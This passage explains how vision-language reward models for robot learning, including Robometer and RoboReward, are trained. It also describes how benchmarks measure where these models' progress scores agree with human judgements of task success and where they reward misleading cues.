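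Generating text for each frame takes time. SOLE-R1 needed about one second per frame on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Through their public interfaces, GPT-5 took 9 seconds and Gemini 3 Pro took 8. The models have to score a video's frames one at a time because each score depends on the previous one. The real robot acted once a second and received its rewards after each attempt. Schroeder and colleagues stopped the SOLE-R1 experiments after two hours. The experiments with general models took up to five hours, even though these models scored only half the frames.

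### Asking which of two is better

Comparing two attempts can be easier than scoring each one. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which VLM-AR3L followed in 2026, takes its training signal from such comparisons. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the VLM receives two images and the goal, describes what each image shows, and then answers which one better achieves the goal or that there is no discernible difference.

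The answers become training data for a separate reward model. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each image or video its own score $R$ and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that A is preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the VLM's answers. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

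The method needs no human labels, but each task requires many VLM queries and its own reward model. The quality of that reward model also depends on the accuracy of the VLM's answers. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the *RL-VLM-F* prompt and the final frames of two attempts at the same task, it picked the better attempt 56% of the time. A final frame may not show what happened earlier, such as whether the robot knocked something over.

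### How Robometer reads scores from hidden states

Robometer (Liang et al., March 2026) combines comparisons with progress labels. It computes its scores from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM with 4 billion parameters.

During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos. Liang and colleagues add a progress token after each frame of the first video and a preference token after the second video. The network uses these tokens, which don't stand for any words, to collect the information it needs for a score. Small additional networks turn each progress token's hidden state into a progress score and a probability of success, and the preference token's hidden state into a choice between the videos.

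A token's hidden state depends only on what comes before it, so the progress token after the third frame depends only on the instruction and the first three frames. A robot needs a progress estimate that works this way while it is still acting, because later frames don't exist yet. The preference token comes last, so it can depend on both videos. The second video has no progress tokens because they would also depend on the first video, and in normal use there is only one video.

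The training loss is the sum of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

For the preference loss, let $q$ be the predicted probability that the first video is better, and let $y$ be 1 if it is and 0 if the second is better. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\big[y\log q+(1-y)\log(1-q)\big].$$

If the model gives the first video a 90% chance of being better, the loss is 0.11 when the first video is better and 2.30 when the second is.

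The progress loss uses frame order, $t/T$, as the label for successful videos. Robometer divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each, $\hat p_{t,i}$. The label becomes a set of target weights $b_{t,i}$ on the two nearest bin centres. If these are 0.45 and 0.55, a label of 0.52 puts a weight of 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} b_{t,i}\log \hat p_{t,i}.$$

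The final score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities. When two widely separated values are both likely, the average falls between them, whereas REMORA picks one of the peaks.

The success loss trains the model to output a probability of success $\hat s_t$ for each frame:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\big[s_t\log\hat s_t+(1-s_t)\log(1-\hat s_t)\big].$$

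The label $s_t$ is 1 once the task is complete and 0 before. The weights $w_t$ compensate for having more frames before completion than after. Training leaves out frames just before the end, where even a person might be unsure of the label.

### A million executions and three kinds of pairs

Robometer's training set contains 1,059,370 executions from 21 embodiments. Each pairing of a video with an instruction counts as one execution, so two camera views of the same attempt can count separately, as can a long recording and the shorter steps cut from it. About 80% of the executions come from collections that Liang and colleagues class as expert demonstrations. Another 13% come from collections that include failures, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulated. The rest of the training set consists of human video and paired recordings of people and robots.

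Recordings often continue after the task is done, which would make the progress labels too low. To correct this, Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each source and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source. Frames after the resulting cut-off get a progress label of 1. In some sources, including EPIC-KITCHENS, the end points varied too much for a single cut-off, so the team used those sources only for comparisons, which don't require knowing exactly when a task ended.

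The training program makes the comparison pairs itself, in three ways:

1. **Different outcomes.** Both videos have the instruction "put the red cup in the sink", but one attempt succeeds and the other fails or gets less far. The program needs to know only which did better, so a failed attempt can be useful without a progress label for every frame.
2. **Different tasks.** One video shows the red cup going into the sink and the other shows a robot folding a towel. The program picks one of the two instructions, and the video that matches it wins. As in ReWiND, the other video's correct progress is zero. Half of these pairs come from within one dataset, so the model can't always tell the videos apart by the room or the camera.
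3. **Rewinding.** The program compares part of a successful video with a worse version of it, either rewound as in ReWiND or played entirely backwards.

Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, spread evenly over the chosen part of the recording. If their lengths varied, the model could use length as a clue to quality. For example, a rewound clip has more frames than the original, so a model could learn to prefer the shorter one regardless of what the videos show. However, eight frames spread over a one-minute attempt are more than eight seconds apart, so a robot could drop a cup and pick it up again between two of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss important earlier events in very long tasks.

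Training Robometer took about two days on four H200 graphics processors. Each of the 6,500 training steps used 64 pairs of videos, for a total of 416,000 pairs. These contain at most 832,000 different videos, so much of the dataset was never used. To score a new attempt at every moment, Robometer has to run once per moment, each time on eight frames from the video up to that point.

### What each part of Robometer contributes

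Liang and colleagues tested versions of Robometer on recordings from six unfamiliar scenes. The table gives each version's VOC on successful videos, its Kendall rank agreement, and the average gap between its final scores for successes and failures. Kendall rank agreement measures, from −1 to 1, how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

| Version | VOC | Kendall rank agreement | Gap between success and failure |
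|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences, no failed executions | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed executions | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Smaller network instead of the pretrained VLM | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

As with ReWiND, testing only on successful videos would not have revealed the differences between the first three versions. Preferences helped even without failed executions, because the program can still make pairs by rewinding videos and mixing tasks.

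The last row shows that the training data and losses are not enough by themselves. But it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on images and text, because the replacement also differs from the VLM in design and size. It was a version of ReWiND's transformer enlarged to 500 million parameters, an eighth of the VLM's size.

Removing any one kind of pair lowered rank agreement. It fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without pairs that show different outcomes, to 0.56 without pairs that show different tasks, and to 0.48 without rewound pairs. Rewound pairs may matter most because the program can rewind any successful recording, while pairs with different outcomes come from a few collections, most of them simulated.

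Giving the model both videos together mattered even more. When Liang and colleagues scored each video separately and trained on the difference between the scores, as in the Bradley–Terry method, rank agreement was only 0.33.

Robometer can also be a starting point for a more specialised model. Liang and colleagues trained it further on the RoboFAC collection, using a method that adjusts a small number of added weights and needs only one graphics processor. Its rank agreement on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.79. After the same training, the original Qwen3-VL-4B had a rank agreement of only 0.07, although it learned to follow the order of frames fairly well, with a VOC of 0.70.

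## How well do the scores agree with human judgements of success?

Researchers check a reward model by running it on recordings that people have already judged. How good the model looks depends on how the researchers measure agreement with those judgements, and on whether the failures in the test really happened or are successful recordings relabelled as failures.

### Error, rank and order

For models that give grades, the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade $\hat r_i$ and the correct grade $r_i$ over $N$ executions:

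$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

Suppose people grade four attempts at putting the red cup in the sink 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a model grades them 5, 5, 2 and 4. The grades differ by 0, 1, 0 and 3, so the average error is 1.0. This is a weak result, because a model that answered 3 every time would have an error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common. The average also doesn't show whether the model grades too high or too low. Grading a failure 4 instead of 1 adds as much to the error as grading a success 2 instead of 5, but only the first mistake rewards a robot for failing.

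Kendall rank agreement, written $\tau_a$, ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. It looks at pairs of attempts at the same task and counts the pairs that the model's final scores put in the right order, $C$, those they put in the wrong order, $D$, and the ties, $T$:

$$\tau_a = \frac{C-D}{C+D+T}.$$

If a failed, a partly successful and a successful attempt receive final scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so $\tau_a$ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the last two scores had been equal, $\tau_a$ would have been 0.67. Without ties, a $\tau_a$ of 0.5 means the model ordered 75% of the pairs correctly.

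GVL's measure, value-order correlation (VOC), is the correlation between the ranks of the scores in a single video and the order of its frames. If four frames score 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, the scores rank 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the correlation of those ranks with 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0.8. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues instead correlated Robometer's raw scores with time, which would give 0.83 for the same video.

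A program that ignores the images and returns $t/T$ gets a perfect VOC. For four frames, its scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and their correlation with time is exactly 1. It gives the same scores whether the robot puts the cup in the sink, drops it or never moves. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues included such a program in a comparison of reward models. Its VOC of 1.000 was higher than that of every real model, but its Kendall agreement was zero because it gives every finished video a final score of 1 and so never ranks one attempt above another.

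VOC can also be low when the scores are correct. If the red cup is in the sink by the second of four frames and the robot then waits, the correct scores are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and their correlation with time is only 0.77. This may explain why Robometer's VOC on nine datasets related to its training data was lowest, at 0.79, on BC-Z, where recordings stop at widely varying times after the task is done.

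### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues released RoboRewardBench in January 2026 along with their RoboReward models. It has 2,831 human-checked examples held out for testing, which cover 14 embodiments and include views from cameras on the robot and beside it. They gave 22 models each video with its instruction and asked for a grade from 1 to 5. The table shows mean absolute error for eight of them, with a separate column for the *RoboArena* part, which contains real policy failures.

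| Rank in January 2026 | Model | Overall error | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The best model was off by about two-thirds of a grade on average. Four of the 22 models had average errors above 1.2, which is what a model would get by always answering 3 if the grades were evenly spread. The rankings date from January and don't include the general-purpose models released since.

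Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh even though Google had trained it on robot data and designed it to estimate progress. Lee and colleagues looked at some of its mistakes in scoring a real arm. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that pulled the drawer open. Asked to describe the first video, it recognised the objects but filled in the usual ending, writing that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box back.

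Accuracy varies far more between datasets than between models ranked next to each other. These are the errors of three models on five of the benchmark's 23 parts.

| Part of the benchmark | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing (UCSD) | 0.100 | 0.480 | 0.370 |
| Pushing and turning objects (KAIST) | 0.396 | 0.774 | 1.491 |
| Picking and stacking (Berkeley RPT) | 0.674 | 0.581 | 0.395 |
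| Setting a table, making coffee (Austin VIOLA) | 1.200 | 0.317 | 0.283 |
| Unfolding a towel with two arms (Tokyo) | 1.394 | 1.592 | 1.789 |

RoboReward 8B is nearly perfect on the first dataset and possibly worse than always guessing 3 on the last. Its starting model, Qwen3-VL 8B, had an error of 0.700 on Austin VIOLA, so the reward training increased the error on that dataset. The UCSD data contributed 2,384 training examples, compared with 167 from Austin VIOLA and 161 from the towel dataset. Scarce data can't fully explain the differences, though, because the LSMO dataset contributed only 97 examples and RoboReward 8B's error on it was 0.493. The towel dataset seems to be hard in itself, since all 22 models had an error of at least 1.0 on it. Someone choosing a reward model for one laboratory therefore learns little from the overall rank and would do better to grade a few dozen local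 recordings by hand.

The top two models are also closer than they look, because GPT-5 mini was more accurate than RoboReward 8B on 12 of the 23 parts. The overall error is a plain average over the parts, so 19 recordings of a wheelchair-mounted arm count as much as the 1,000 from *RoboArena*. But the gap would be wider if every execution counted equally, with an error of about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and about 0.76 for GPT-5 mini.

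The weighting also matters because *RoboArena*, the only part with natural failures, supplies 35% of the examples but 4% of the overall score. The other 96% measures how well a model grades competent robot motion with a changed instruction or an early ending.

The labels may also favour GPT-5 mini, which helped to make them. Each example's reviewer saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and could only accept or reject the example. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples. GPT-5 mini came second overall but fifth on *RoboArena*, where the grades come from the people who ran the robots. Favourable labels could explain the difference, but real failures may also be harder for this model.

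### Scenes that no model had seen

Most of the robots and rooms in RoboRewardBench also appear in RoboReward's training set. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues point out that earlier developers mostly tested on held-out parts of their own training datasets. To avoid this, Liang's team recorded new executions at three universities. The set includes 571 executions on five types of robot, in scenes absent from the training data of every model they compared. For each task, they collected failed, partly successful and successful attempts. In the table, VOC covers only successful videos, and Kendall agreement uses the final scores of all three groups.

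| Model | VOC | Kendall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B, without a goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there were no ties, a Kendall agreement of 0.64 would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly, against 75% for RoboReward 4B. With the same data as RoboReward (second-last row), Robometer's method raised agreement by 0.05. Its own much larger dataset, which includes many real and simulated failures, added another 0.09, so the data accounts for more of the lead than the method does.

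The test puts the other models at a disadvantage in several ways. Robo-Dopamine is designed to take a picture of the goal, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues withheld so that every model had the same information. They ran RoboReward on each frame separately to get a curve. RoboReward also produces more ties because it has only five grades. Kendall agreement counts a tie as half right and half wrong, so RoboReward gains nothing from a pair it could have separated on a finer scale.

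RoboReward 8B had a much lower error than RoboReward 4B on RoboRewardBench (0.67 versus 0.85), but it ranked unfamiliar attempts slightly worse. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage on RoboRewardBench to the benchmark's five-grade scale and single verdict per execution. They also trained a version of Robometer with five possible outputs on RoboReward's data. Its error on RoboRewardBench was 0.75, between those of the two RoboReward models.

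Robometer's agreement also depends on the robot. It was 0.87 across only 30 executions on a small arm called the SO-101, and 0.48 across 150 executions on a pair of low-cost Koch arms. As on RoboRewardBench, the average gives every collection the same weight, so a small collection affects it as much as a large one.

Robometer compared 500 random pairs of videos from each collection. When both videos showed attempts at the same task, it picked the better one 82.5% of the time. When they showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. Recognising the wrong task is evidently easier than recognising a poor attempt at the right one. GPT-5 mini chose correctly for 56% of the same-task pairs, using only the final frames, and 65% of the different-task pairs.

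Specialised reward models no longer always outperform general-purpose models. On RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang, Lin and colleagues built from other real executions in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a Kendall agreement of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Robometer and 0.31 for RoboReward 4B.

### Sorting successes from failures

Many uses only require judging whether the robot succeeded or failed. To test such judgements, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used 30 successful and 70 failed executions by a Franka arm on seven tasks. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as a dropped object or spilled contents. In the other half, the robot stalled, went back and forth or stopped too early.

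Robometer has no output for failure, so a program infers failure from its progress scores. The program computes the correlation between progress and time over a short sliding window, typically five scores long. If the correlation falls below −0.5, progress is clearly going backwards and the program flags a failure. An execution counts as a success if the program flags no failure, or if Robometer's own probability of success reaches 0.5.

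| Model | Failures caught | Successes recognised | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |
| RoboReward 4B | 69% | 63% | 0.74 |
| Robometer | 77% | 70% | 0.81 |

The figures are averages over the seven tasks. The F1 score is calculated here for detecting failures. Because 70 of the 100 executions failed, a model can score well even if it flags too many executions as failures. A detector that flagged every execution would have an F1 score of 0.82 on the whole set, as good as Robometer's.

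Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the first two columns, so a model that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Robometer scores about 0.74, RoboReward 0.66 and GPT-5 mini 0.60. Even Robometer wrongly flags three in ten successes as failures. On towel folding, it caught 54% of failures and recognised 56% of successes, barely better than guessing.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is a much larger test of the same kind. It uses 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets, 12 real and two simulated, and keeps their original outcome labels. General-purpose vision-language models, except the smallest, did better than models fine-tuned to detect robot failures. The fine-tuned models even did worse than the pretrained models they started from.

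This seems to contradict the gains from training RoboReward and Robometer, but the tests and models differ. Lee and colleagues measured RoboReward mostly on datasets that had also supplied its training examples, and even there the training made results worse on Austin VIOLA. Robometer did well in unfamiliar scenes after training on a million executions. Fine-tuning can help, but a model that has learned what counts as failure in one dataset may lose some of its general ability to judge executions in others.

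*FailBench* also shows that the models' accuracy depends more on the visual evidence needed for a verdict than on the kind of robot or the type of task. The models are nearly always right when an object visibly moves to a new place, but they perform close to chance when success depends on whether two things touch. No model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. A peg resting on the rim of its hole can look much like one that has gone in. More training on the same camera views may not solve this, because those views may not show whether the task succeeded.

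Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to predict success when the evidence is ambiguous. GPT-5 mini did the same in the Robometer test, where it classified every success and four-fifths of the failures as successful. Someone using such a model to collect successful demonstrations would also keep most of the failed ones.

### Where the failures come from

The benchmarks differ in what they count as a failure, and some contain none.

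| Test | Recordings | Judgement to match | Source of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench | 2,831 | Grade from 1 to 5 | Natural in the 1,000 *RoboArena* executions; constructed from successes in the rest |
| Robometer's unfamiliar scenes | 571 | Failed, partly successful or successful | Real robots, with failures that researchers collected for each task |
| *FailBench* | 2,197 | Success or failure | Mostly real datasets, two simulated |
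| *OpenGVL* | 200 | Order of the frames | No failures |

*OpenGVL* (2025) is a public benchmark built on GVL's shuffled-frame test. Every recording is an expert demonstration, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would give a failed attempt a lower score. It also uses the same prompt and randomness setting throughout. In TOPReward's tests, extra formatting nearly halved one model's VOC, which suggests that another prompt could change the leaderboard order.

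*OpenGVL* is more useful for checking datasets. If a model usually follows the order of frames in demonstrations but fails on one recording, something may be wrong with that recording. *OpenGVL* used this check to find problems affecting whole public datasets as well as faults in individual recordings. A person still has to look at each flagged video, because the error may be in the model's output instead.

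Even a real failure may be unrepresentative if a person staged it, for example by knocking over a cup, because policies can fail in ways that people don't think to stage. The failures in *RoboArena* come from policies, so they are the closest to those a reward model encounters in training, but they all involve one type of robot arm. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that no earlier benchmark for reward models took all of its failures from natural executions.

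### Ranking finished attempts

Good results on these tests support using a model to rank or filter finished executions. One of Robometer's experiments tests this use directly. For each of two tasks, a small collection contained three successes, two partial successes and two failures, mixed with videos of other tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used each model to select the five videos whose scores for the instruction rose most steadily. For both tasks, Robometer's five were the three successes and two partial successes. RoboReward's five included two failures for opening a drawer, and consisted of two failures and three videos of other tasks for unzipping a pencil case.

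VOC works here because Robometer's scores depend on the instruction. A video of a robot stirring a pot, for example, should get flat, low scores for "unzip the pencil case". The filter gets worse as this dependence weakens. If a model's scores rose steadily with time whatever the instruction, every video would get a perfect VOC and the filter would retrieve videos at random.

Mean absolute error and Kendall agreement use one score per execution, and the VOC results above come from successful videos, so none of them shows whether the scores are right in the middle of a failed attempt. Suppose a model raises its score when a robot drops the red cup, then lowers it again three seconds later. The final score is still right, so the error doesn't affect any of these measures, and someone filtering recordings would never notice it. But if each change in the score were used as a reward, the robot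 would have earned a reward for the drop.

Benchmarks also test reward models on a fixed set of videos, but a policy's behaviour changes as it trains. Lee and colleagues did find in simulation that more accurate reward models led to better policies. But as a policy improves its score, it produces attempts that no test set included, and more of the attempts that the reward model overrates.

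## Which misleading cues do the models reward?

When a robot puts the red cup in the sink, the gripper usually moves towards the sink, time passes, the cup leaves the counter, and the last camera image shows a cup in a sink. A reward model trained mostly on successful videos can raise its score in response to any of these cues, and the score will still look right on other successful videos. The mistakes appear when a cue doesn't match progress on the task, for example when the gripper reaches the sink without the cup.

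Ordinary recordings contain few such cases, so Liang, Lin and colleagues deliberately selected them for RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks, so the policies themselves produced the failures. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 versions of specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

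### Labels that follow the state of the task

To make the labels, Liang and colleagues first split each instruction into units that earn credit. "Put both cups in the sink" would have two units, one per cup. Each unit has a rule for keeping its credit. A placement loses credit if something undoes it, while a required action, such as pressing a button, keeps its credit after the robot moves on. Annotators then marked when each completion, failed attempt and loss of credit happened, partly by checking events that models had proposed. A program turned these events into a score for every moment.

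In one execution, a robot told to put books back on a shelf gets a book into place and then sweeps the book and the shelf off the table. The label drops to zero at that moment, whereas a score that accumulated credit for completed actions would have ended at 0.25. The two methods give different final scores in over a third of the executions.

Four test suites use the labels to test whether models reward a cue that usually accompanies success, even when the execution doesn't deserve credit. Each suite pairs an execution that deserves credit with one that shares the cue but doesn't.

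| Suite | What both have in common | Deserves credit | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | A wiping motion | The stain is gone | The gripper was empty and the stain remains |
| Constraints | A clean grasp, carry and release | The product is in the right basket | The product is in the wrong basket |
| Persistence | A book reaches the shelf | The book stays there | The shelf falls over |
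| Visibility | The same execution | A camera shows the outcome | No outcome is in view, so the model should report that it cannot judge |

### Noticing lost progress

The main test covers every one-second step in which the label changes. There are 17,381 of these steps, and the label falls in 1,702 of them, about a tenth. Precision, $P$, is the share of a model's predicted falls that are real. Recall, $R$, is the share of real falls that the model predicts. The F1 score combines the two:

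$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If progress really falls ten times and a model predicts eight falls, four of them correctly, it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.44. A program that predicted a fall at every step of the benchmark would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of about 0.18.

Liang and colleagues queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In one, the model receives all the frames of a video in order and gives each a completion percentage. In the other, it receives two frames taken one second apart and must answer whether the later one is closer to the goal or further from it.

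| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of frames | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

VLAC-Cut, a 30-billion-parameter successor to VLAC, has the best result among specialised models that receive a single camera view. Robometer is only slightly above the program that always predicts a fall, and RoboReward-4B is well below it. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse for this test, and its output stays the same on 73% of the steps. Most other specialised models have the opposite problem. The median one predicts a fall on a quarter of the steps where the task is advancing, and these errors would penalise a robot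 for making progress.

When GPT-6.1 Sol scores a whole video, it is usually right when it lowers its score, but it misses three-quarters of the falls. Showing it pairs of frames instead raises recall but cuts precision by more than half. All seven general-purpose models shifted in the same direction, so the results depend on both the model and how it is asked.

Some of the missed falls come from a labelling convention. The program that computes the labels gives provisional credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails. A missed grasp therefore counts as a fall even though the robot had achieved nothing, and a model that raises its score only once the cup reaches the sink has no increase to reverse. Half of all falls come at the end of such failed attempts. But another 41% follow a drop or a failed release, and the general-purpose models still detected only 12% to 39% of those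 when they scored whole videos.

### Choosing the best finished attempt

The same models do much better when they only have to compare finished executions. In 28 tasks where the executions ended at different levels of completion, Liang and colleagues checked whether the execution with the highest final score was the most complete. This was true in 85% of tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. For TOPReward it was true in 38%, below the 44% expected from choosing at random.

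They also ranked all the executions by each model's final score and kept the top tenth. All of Robometer's selections were complete successes, as were 93% of RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward is one of the best filters in the study even though it is the worst specialised model at detecting falls, because filtering uses only the final score.

### Motion without an effect

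Even a final score can be wrong if the robot makes the right motions but fails the task. To measure this, Liang and colleagues compared the final score of each of 34 failed executions from the action and constraint suites with the final scores of completed executions of the same task. They counted a failure as false credit if it scored at least as high as the median success.

Flora-Rewarder gave false credit to 3% of the failures (a single execution), GPT-6.1 Sol to 6% and Robometer to 9%. The figure was 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC's 8-billion-parameter version. With 34 executions, the order of the best few models could easily change, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be luck. VLAC-Cut's result is surprising because it leads the single-view specialised models at detecting falls.

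In one of these failures, a robot makes the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and the can later tips over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine models gave this video, and six of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their score after the failed watering.

Lee and colleagues found a similar mistake by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the model that had wrongly described a closed drawer as successfully pulled open. The instruction was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The video ends with the gripper apparently still holding the monkey above the towel, but the model gave it the top grade of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the gripper lowered the monkey and placed it on the cloth. For the drawer that did open, its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, "ready to grasp". In all three cases, the model described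 the objects and the approach well, but it got the last second or two, which decide the grade, wrong.

General-purpose models also respond to completed actions that don't advance the task. On the 922 steps of this kind in RRM-Bench-1K, the three models that did best with pairs of frames predicted a rise about ten percentage points more often than on steps where neither the actions nor the task had advanced. Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1 showed no such difference, but this is weak evidence that they ignore such actions, because they predict rises so often. They predicted one on 51% to 72% of the steps where the task was going backwards, and Robometer did so on 74%.

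### The wrong object or destination

Lowering a cup neatly into the wrong sink looks like progress unless you check it against the instruction, whereas a cup slipping looks like a setback whatever the instruction was.

Liang and colleagues measured this with the 54 falls that follow a placement at a wrong destination. They compared each model's recall on these falls with the share of all steps on which it predicts a fall, because a model that predicted falls at random on 40% of steps would also catch 40% of these. No general-purpose model's recall exceeded its overall prediction rate by more than 4 percentage points. On drops and failed releases, the same models exceeded that rate by 10 to 36 points. This suggests that they can detect when an object has fallen but barely detect when it is in the wrong place.

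Specialised models did somewhat better here. Robometer and the smaller VLAC model exceeded their own rates by 19 points, though no specialised model detected more than half of the wrong placements. Robometer tells two different tasks apart almost perfectly, but a wrong destination is much harder to detect because the robot is still doing the right kind of task with the right kind of movement.

In one wrist-camera video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score kept rising to full progress. Several specialised models lowered their scores at the release and then raised them again. Of the nine models plotted, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero. Like the unsafe behaviour that Tian and colleagues found reward models overrating, this error makes little visual difference but matters a lot to the person who gave the instruction. Rewarding this error gives a policy in training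 little reason to avoid wrong-object failures, in which it performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

Another test keeps the video the same and changes how much the instruction requires. When the red cup is in the sink but a second cup is not, "put the red cup in the sink" is complete and "put both cups in the sink" is half done, so the narrower instruction should get the higher score. Across 322 such comparisons, general-purpose models scoring whole videos gave it the higher score 68% to 90% of the time. The Robo-Dopamine models did so only 29% to 38% of the time, and VLAC-Cut did so 39% of the time. These specialised models' scores seem to depend mainly on how far the robot has got through its movements, and only weakly on the point at which the instruction is complete.

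### The wording of the instruction

A score should change when the instruction asks for something different, but not when the instruction is only reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested the second requirement in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrases that they had checked for equivalent meaning. The paraphrases change individual words, the sentence structure, or how they express the action and goal.

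Rewording alone could change the verdict on the same video from failure to success. Scores varied more as the wording moved further from the original. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned in writing before answering were reliably more consistent.

Specialised reward models trained on scored executions were substantially more stable. However, a model can be stable simply by ignoring the text, and the scope test above suggests that some specialised models do give the text too little weight. A good reward model has to pass both tests, and the two benchmarks don't establish that any single model does. Changing "put" to "place" in an instruction halfway through an experiment may therefore change the reward.

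### A result that comes undone

The models were better at detecting setbacks, where the robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of them, 40 percentage points above its usual rate of predicting a setback. The 8-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%, 35 points above its own rate, but RoboReward detected none. Every general-purpose model exceeded its usual rate, however Liang and colleagues queried it.

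These results come from 66 one-second steps in seven executions, so a few dramatic accidents may account for them. A shelf toppling with its books changes far more of the picture than a product in the wrong basket. Yet on the video of the falling shelf, four of the nine models plotted did not drop close to zero. The scores from VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, a model that reasons about progress before scoring it, ended higher than before the shelf fell.

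The models treated repeated failure differently in a flower-arranging video where the robot fails three times before two flowers stay in the vase, leaving the task half done. Both Robo-Dopamine models lowered their scores at each failure and ended near the correct score. VLAC-Cut's and PRIMO-R1's scores rose through every failure. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose each time the robot carried a flower and dropped back when the carry ended, even when the flower stayed in the vase, so it finished near zero. These drops were responses to the end of a movement, but any that coincided with a flower falling out would have counted as correct.

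### Elapsed time

Training on videos of successful tasks encourages reward models to raise their scores as time passes. Liang and colleagues examined this in 131 executions where progress goes up and down or the task ends unfinished. For each execution, they calculated how closely a model's scores followed elapsed time and how closely they followed the task label. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores followed time more closely than the label in most executions. This happened in 75% of executions for Robometer, about 70% for RoboReward and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

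The gap between the two correlations is usually small, with a median of no more than 0.05 for every evaluator, partly because time and progress still mostly advance together in imperfect executions. This is evidence that the models' scores follow elapsed time more closely than progress, but it falls well short of showing that the models only count frames.

VOC, the usual test on successful videos, does not reveal this bias. RoboReward has a VOC of 0.81 and almost never detects a fall. Flora-Rewarder has the highest VOC of any specialised model, 0.92, but the score it gave stayed near 0.5 when the shelf fell over. In about a third of pairs of specialised models, the one with the higher VOC is worse at detecting falls. VOC and fall detection agree more closely among the seven general-purpose models.

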